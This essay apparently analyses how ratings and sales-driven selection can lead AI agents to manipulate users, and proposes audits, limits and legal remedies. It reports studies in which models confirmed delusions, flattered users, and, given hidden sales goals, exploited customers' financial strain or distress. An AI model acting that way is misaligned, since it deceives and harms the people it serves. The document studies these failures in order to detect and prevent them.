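Evidence from real users comes from the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues. They call the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions its disempowerment potential, and they rated each of the three from none to severe. The rates come from the summary by Anthropic:

| Type | What counts as severe | How often it was severe |
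|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard with only four levels, so the rates are approximate.

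About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an overall average is a poor measure of the potential for harm in personal advice.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. The potential for harm was higher in conversations where the user seemed more vulnerable, but people in a crisis also ask riskier questions, so this does not prove that Claude treated vulnerable people worse. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a few people had many such conversations or many people had one each.

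Conversations with moderate or severe potential generally received more thumbs-ups than average. But ratings were below average when there were signs that the user had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not really theirs. This drop is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret.

Ratings stayed above average among people who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to have acted on them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the false beliefs. Hindsight ratings don't protect these people, so someone else has to check the facts.

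Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favours such answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. The share of selected answers that were disempowering hardly changed with the number of answers to choose from. This suggests that training on this reward model would probably not make the problem much worse, but would not fix it either. However, the model that classified the answers was unreliable, which may have hidden a small effect.

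### Changing one fact about the user

The most direct test for targeted harm changes one fact about the user and keeps the request the same. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 15 models that played customer service assistants. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it the hidden goal of promoting the other one. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With it, the model cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

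The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as whether money was extremely tight or not an issue. For each version, Jiang and colleagues measured how often the model used that sentence to push its goal. They then calculated

targeting = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where V is the rate for vulnerable customers, C is the rate for the others, and 1 and 0 mean with and without the goal. Subtracting the second difference removes any increase that affects both groups equally.

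For the nine open models combined, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain, 6.7 for distress and −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject. The models exploited this last group less than they exploited more knowledgeable customers, so an auditor cannot assume which traits an agent will exploit. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or financial strain, while GPT-6.1 Sol hardly promoted the hidden goal.

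These models received their goal as an instruction instead of learning it from feedback. The same formula works for selection if the auditor compares the agent before and after training.

### A subgroup audit

An audit for harm to a minority could have five steps:

1. Inspect the conversations that the agent learns from, since general test questions may not trigger the behaviour. Take random samples from the best-rated, the worst-rated and all other conversations, and check them for harm and for signs of vulnerability. If people in distress account for 2% of all conversations but 10% of the best-rated ones, find out what the agent is telling them.
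2. Write pairs of test users who make the same request but differ in one trait. Put the trait in the stored notes in some pairs and in the wording of the message in others. Continue for at least two turns, because an agent may recognise susceptible people only by their replies.
3. Give the pairs to the agent before and after each round of training, and have reviewers who do not know the trait judge the answers. They should score harm, not every difference, because a good agent may well be gentler with someone in distress.
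4. Search for traits that nobody thought of. Attach a few thousand varied artificial profiles to the same requests and see which profiles get the worst answers. Some will do badly by chance, so repeat the test with new profiles that share the suspicious trait.
5. Follow a sample of users over time instead of only judging single conversations. Anthropic points out that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and may miss harm that builds up gradually.

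With invented numbers, the paired test might show how often an agent encourages a purchase that the user cannot afford:

| Notes about the user | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the assistant's advice | 4% | 19% |
| Makes independent decisions | 4% | 6% |

Targeting is (19 − 4) − (6 − 4) = 13 percentage points. With about 135 independent answers in each of the four cells, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large. If 2% of real users are trusting, the overall rate rises from 4% to only 6.3%, compared with 6% without any targeting.

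Such an audit deals with very sensitive information, so the auditor should use artificial users wherever possible. Sharma and colleagues had language models read real conversations, while the researchers worked with counts and summaries of groups of similar conversations. The summaries were not always accurate, so people should check some of them against conversations that users have agreed to share. The company should also leave very small groups out of its reports and, once it has calculated the results, delete the labels that mark individuals as vulnerable.

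Above all, those labels should not reach the agent by accident, because a clear sign that someone is vulnerable makes it rewarding for the agent to target a small minority. A company may want to include such notes on purpose, since they made larger models more cautious in the therapy setting. If it does, it should repeat the paired test with those notes after every round of training.

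## Setting limits that feedback cannot trade away

An audit may find that an agent talks trusting users into purchases they cannot afford. If the same agent also sells more than any other version, the company's decision to keep or reject it will depend on how its selection process counts the harm.

### Weights and constraints

A company can put a weight on honesty by subtracting points from an agent's score for false claims. Or it can impose a constraint by excluding every version that makes too many false claims and comparing sales only among the rest.

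The invented numbers below describe four versions of a sales agent. At a weight of 1, a version loses one point for each percentage point of its conversations that contain a false claim.

| Version | Sales per 100 conversations | Conversations with a false claim | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 | Within a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20 | 1% | 19 | 18 | Yes |
| Polished | 22 | 1.5% | 20.5 | 19 | Yes |
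| Pushy | 27 | 6% | 21 | 15 | No |
| Ruthless | 40 | 9% | 31 | 22 | No |

Suppose the company starts with the first three versions. The pushy one wins at weight 1, so the company doubles the weight, and the polished one wins. Further training then produces the ruthless version, which sells so much that it wins even at weight 2. With a 2% limit, the polished version wins both before and after the ruthless one appears.

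If misleading people only subtracts a weighted penalty from an agent's score, selection will still favor deception whenever it adds more to the score than the penalty removes. A weight of 3 would also have kept out the ruthless version, but nobody could have known that 3 was enough before that version existed.

A developer can apply a limit during training by adjusting the weight automatically. After each round, the weight rises in proportion to how far the agent exceeds the limit, and falls when the agent is below it. If the limit is 2% and the agent makes false claims in 5% of conversations, it is 3 percentage points over, so a step size of 0.5 raises the weight by 1.5 for the next round. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) trains language models this way, with one model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. Extra sales cannot offset violations indefinitely, because the weight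 keeps rising for as long as the agent breaks the limit.

A limit on the average false-claim rate can miss an agent that lies only to a small group of users. If 2% of users are susceptible, an agent that lied to all of them and to nobody else would have a false-claim rate of 2% and would pass a 2% limit. The limit therefore has to hold for each group of users that the company can test separately.

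Under a constraint, an agent also gets no credit for improving once it is within the limit, so it makes sense to keep a modest weight on honesty as well. Constraints work best when there are few of them. If a company also constrains tone, length and humour, hardly any version will pass, and people will get used to granting exceptions.

### Checks that can block a launch

OpenAI promised checks that could block a launch after it withdrew its flattering update, but a company can have such a check and still relax it. A company should set the limit and the test before anyone has seen the sales figures, because afterwards someone will have a good argument for loosening the limit.

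The check also has to allow for chance. Suppose experts read 1,000 of a version's conversations and find false claims in 1.5% of them. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, so the version should not pass a 2% limit yet. If they find the same share in 3,000 conversations, the highest plausible rate falls to about 1.9%, and the version can pass.

Repeated attempts weaken even a careful test. If a version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, a team that submits 20 slightly different such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Testers should therefore count attempts, use new questions each time and require stronger evidence before passing a version that follows many failures.

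Who runs the check matters at least as much as its design. The best evidence I know of outside software comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some of these plants at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

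An AI company could copy most of this arrangement:

- The person who can block a launch reports to the board, not to the head of the product, and earns no bonus for growth.
- A launch needs that person's signature, so silence or a missed deadline stops it.
- The board can overrule the block, but only in writing and with reasons that an outside auditor will later read.
- Someone other than the product team chooses the outside auditor, and a second auditor repeats a sample of the tests.

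OpenAI has a board committee that can halt a release over safety and security concerns. A company with a similar body could also let it halt releases over manipulation and flattery. Without a body that has this power, a tester who doubts a release can only try to persuade people whose targets depend on the launch.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude, which moved away from a simple list of rules, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026).

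| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The model should push back politely instead of agreeing with everything (February 2025) | Claude should not flatter, and should be diplomatic without being dishonest |
| Engagement and reliance | The model should support people's ties to others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance (October 2025) | Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest |
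| Honesty | A default that explicit instructions can override (February 2025) | Not formally a hard constraint, but close to one |

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the February 2025 Model Spec's rules against lying and sycophancy as user-level rules, which developers and users can override with explicit instructions, for example to allow role-play. OpenAI placed the later section on real-world ties at a level that neither can override.

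*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) reserves its hard constraints for potentially catastrophic acts, such as helping to build biological weapons. Claude has to weigh most other considerations against each other. But a business that deploys Claude may not turn it against its users, for instance by having it create false urgency. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming may rely on Claude to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also help them find support elsewhere. Endorsement on reflection is close to the definition of genuine value, and it is just as hard to measure from a thumbs-up.

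Neither document limits how its company selects models. A company could train a model to avoid fostering reliance and then choose between two candidates by how often people come back each day, which would favour the candidate that fostered more reliance. Companies that set rules for a model therefore need matching rules for the people who choose it.

### How well models follow the rules

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution, and its finding of sycophancy in a quarter of relationship conversations supports this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Such tests help find lapses, but they measure a model against rules that the company wrote and can change.

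Independent benchmarks avoid that problem. The best-known one for chatbots, DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025), uses 660 prompts to test for six patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging attachment. Across 14 models, DarkBench found at least one pattern in an average of 48% of replies, ranging from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst. The most common was "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text that the user only wanted rephrased. Flattery appeared in 13% of replies to the prompts that tested for it. These rates are weak evidence about today's models, because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were designed to elicit bad behaviour.

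The scoring method limits what such tests can detect. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), GPT-4o read one message and one reply at a time and marked each pattern as present or absent. A judge that sees a single exchange cannot detect that a companion becomes clingy after three weeks or that a booking failed.

More precise definitions help with some patterns. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a chatbot shows brand bias if it gives one option several warm sentences and the alternative one plain sentence. An auditor can check for this by counting sentences and adjectives, even when nobody knows which option is better. The paper defines flattery as hollow praise of the user, and its definition of false humanity includes claims to remember the smell of bread. To check the definitions, the researchers had people label 150 chatbot turns, 51 of which contained a scripted pattern.

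Users don't always recognize manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral chatbot replies and sometimes mistook the manipulative ones for ordinary help. A low number of complaints therefore can't replace a benchmark.

Agents that shop or fill in forms may be manipulated by other people's dark patterns. *SusBench* (2025) tests this by inserting dark patterns into real websites. Both people and agents were most vulnerable to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information. The vulnerability to hidden information is a reason for a company to check what its agent bought, not just whether it finished the task.

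### How the business model changes the incentive

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that business models that depend on engagement predictably lead to manipulative design. The strength of the incentive to design this way depends on how much the company earns from an extra hour of use.

Suppose an hour of conversation costs a chatbot company 50 cents in computing. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in no extra revenue by talking longer, so counting only the next payment, an extra hour loses money unless it raises the chance of renewal by at least 2.5 percentage points. A flat fee therefore removes much of the reason to prolong conversations, but the company still has reasons to foster attachment and obstruct cancellation.

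If the company instead earns 80 cents an hour from advertising, it makes a profit of 30 cents on every extra hour, whether or not the user gains anything. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users, and said they would not influence the chatbot's answers. That promise, if kept, prevents biased recommendations. But advertising still makes longer conversations more profitable, so an auditor should check both the recommendations and how the company selects for time spent.

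Charging by outcome can be the best way to match payment to genuine value if the company defines the outcome well. Intercom introduced its customer service agent Fin at 99 cents for each resolved conversation. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms it or leaves without asking for more help, which includes customers who give up.

An agent that can solve 70 of every 100 problems and earns a dollar for each resolution will earn $70 if it passes the other 30 customers to a human. If it instead discourages half of those 30 so that they leave, and their cases count as resolved, it earns $85. The business that pays for the agent could check a random 5% of the resolutions it is billed for by contacting the customers. On average, 19 false resolutions would go unnoticed for each one the check uncovers, so the agent's owner would have to lose more than $19 for each one uncovered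 to make false resolutions unprofitable.

### European law in force

Three EU laws apply to these failures, and each requires different proof:

| Law | Failure it reaches | What the authority must show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1) | Manipulation, including of vulnerable people | A manipulative technique or exploited vulnerability that materially distorts behaviour, and actual or reasonably likely significant harm |
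| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | False claims, omissions and undue pressure | A practice likely to lead the average consumer, or the average member of a targeted vulnerable group, to a different transactional decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Dark patterns on online platforms | An interface that deceives or manipulates users, or materially impairs their free choice |

The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority does not have to prove intent to cause harm. In guidelines from the same month, the Commission accepted that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended, including by gaming human feedback. Selection by ratings can therefore lead to a breach. The hardest condition to meet is significant harm. Losing one's savings to gambling that a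 chatbot encouraged might qualify, but ending up with the wrong television would hardly do so. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

The consumer directive does not require significant harm and covers conduct before, during and after a sale, so it is the obvious law to apply to a sales agent's false claims. It is harder to apply to flattery, because the authority has to connect the flattery to a decision. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers. It also applies only to online platforms, so it may not cover a chatbot that answers only its own user.

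All three laws require someone to show that a design influences people, and the company's own A/B tests may be the best evidence. If a company knows from an experiment that a farewell message keeps people who were trying to leave, it will have trouble calling the effect accidental. That could discourage companies from running such tests, so regulators should treat a company that tested for a problem and fixed it more leniently than one that avoided testing.

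### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the consumer directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Companies therefore do not have to follow it yet, and probably will not have to before 2028.

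The proposal would make several failures easier to prove. Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. An annex would prohibit ten practices outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists among them fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority would only have to show that a company used one of these ten practices. The proposal would also make digital contracts easier to cancel, which addresses lock-in.

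The most important change for engagement may be that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A regulator could then act against a chatbot that misleads people into staying, even if they buy nothing. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, streaks and certain AI interactions, but for adults it mostly requires only that users can turn them off. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

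The proposal would also treat people as vulnerable when their circumstances are grave enough to impair their judgement. Many users whom an agent could exploit may not meet that standard. Domínguez de Olazábal says that exhaustion, money worries and loneliness change how people respond to pressure.

With a separate enforcement reform, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover.

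The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, goes further for minors. Providers of companions and general chatbots would have to avoid designs likely to create emotional dependency, and could not by default reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except for safety. Roeingh observes that the proposal does not expressly address model training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like behaviour that fosters dependency. A provider could remove every interface feature that encourages dependency and still select for a model that encourages it through its behaviour.

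### American law

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An agent that invents product features fits the definition of deception. An agent that exploits people in distress could be unfair, but the company will argue that they could have avoided the injury by closing the app.

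For subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC relied on it in the Amazon Prime case. The agency also wrote a more detailed "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's costs. What counts as simple therefore depends largely on individual cases and state laws. California, for example, requires companies to let people who signed up online cancel online.

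New York and California have laws on companion chatbots:

- New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. It also requires a reminder, at the start and at least every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human.
- California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure and a notice if people could mistake the chatbot for a human. Users whom the company knows to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. People who suffer an injury from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

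These duties are easy to check, because an authority only has to show that a notice or procedure is missing. But they do little to change which behaviors user feedback selects for. A companion chatbot can remind its user every three hours that it is software and still send messages begging them not to leave. An early draft of the California law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that part.

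### Objections to outside limits

Digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the off switch on the grounds that some adults enjoy features others find addictive, such as streaks for exercise and language learning, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. Her argument has some force against bans but less against switching such features off by default, which EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) recommends, because anyone who wants a streak can still turn it on. Defaults matter a great deal, as Meta's experience with hidden like counts showed. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak fears that the off switch will become another cookie banner.

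A company could choose its default by asking a random sample of new users to pick between the two options, with neither preselected. It would have no such difficulty deciding whether to limit false claims, because hardly anyone wants a shopping assistant to lie to them.

Vagueness is a more serious objection. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, calls addictive design a made-up category and says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. Its criticism of the word "addictive" seems fair, but a regulator does not need a diagnosis to act on overuse. The experiments with phone users measured self-control problems without diagnosing addiction. Dependency on a companion is harder to define because, as Roeingh notes, comforting a lonely teenager is part of what makes a companion useful. The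 law can be most exact about single acts, such as a companion ignoring a user's goodbye, and a company can measure the rest by paying users to take breaks and making it easy to leave.

Compliance also costs money, and some of the rules overlap. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises the argument that existing laws already partly cover many of these practices. According to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025), Apple, Google and TikTok said much the same in the public consultation. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but the practices spread anyway because each case requires a complex legal assessment. Short lists of banned practices should make cases cheaper for both sides. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, but this includes the value of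 lost time, which is hard to price.

Rules can favour large companies because many of the costs are fixed. An audit that costs $300,000 a year comes to $3 per user for a company with 100,000 users and less than a cent for one with 50 million. Large technology companies have lobbied against the Act, which suggests they expect it to cost them something, but it could still cost their smaller rivals more. Regulators could publish shared test questions and require larger samples from larger companies. The KIDS Act proposal already exempts small firms from monitoring after launch. Exempting them from the limits themselves would be a mistake, since a companion app with a few thousand users can harm each user as much as a large one can.

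### A checklist for designers and auditors

The order matters, because a failure at one step can make the later results misleading.

1. **Define value first.** Write down what would make a counterparty better off by their own standards, and how someone could find out. Include people who have left.
2. **List every signal that selects.** Cover training rewards, launch decisions and staff bonuses. A signal that is missing from the training data may still decide which version the company launches.
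3. **Work out whether repeat dealing is enough.** If cheating pays under pessimistic assumptions, do not rely on the market.
4. **Check what people knew when they responded.** Add a later rating wherever the outcome becomes visible, and independent experts where it does not.
5. **Test what the ratings reward.** Run the test with paired answers. If agreement earns more than correctness, do not select by these ratings alone.
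6. **Set the limits before seeing results.** At a minimum, limit false claims, worse treatment of vulnerable users and interference with leaving. State each limit as a number, with the sample size needed to check it.
7. **Test the agent against the limits, group by group.** Do this before and after every round of training. Compare its claims with the facts and its reports with what it did.
8. **Measure retention with an easy exit.** Compare versions by how many people stay when leaving takes one step, and use paid breaks if habit or attachment may keep them.
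9. **Confirm that someone can say no.** Ask who can block a launch, whom they report to and what their bonus depends on. Then ask for the last launch they stopped. If there has never been one, look at the closest calls.
10. **Check the law in each market.** Record which rule applies to each failure and keep the test results, including the bad ones.
11. **Launch to a random group and keep a holdout.** Leave some users on the old version for a year or more.
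12. **Prepare the withdrawal.** Decide which findings would trigger it, and run the same tests on the version that would replace the new one.
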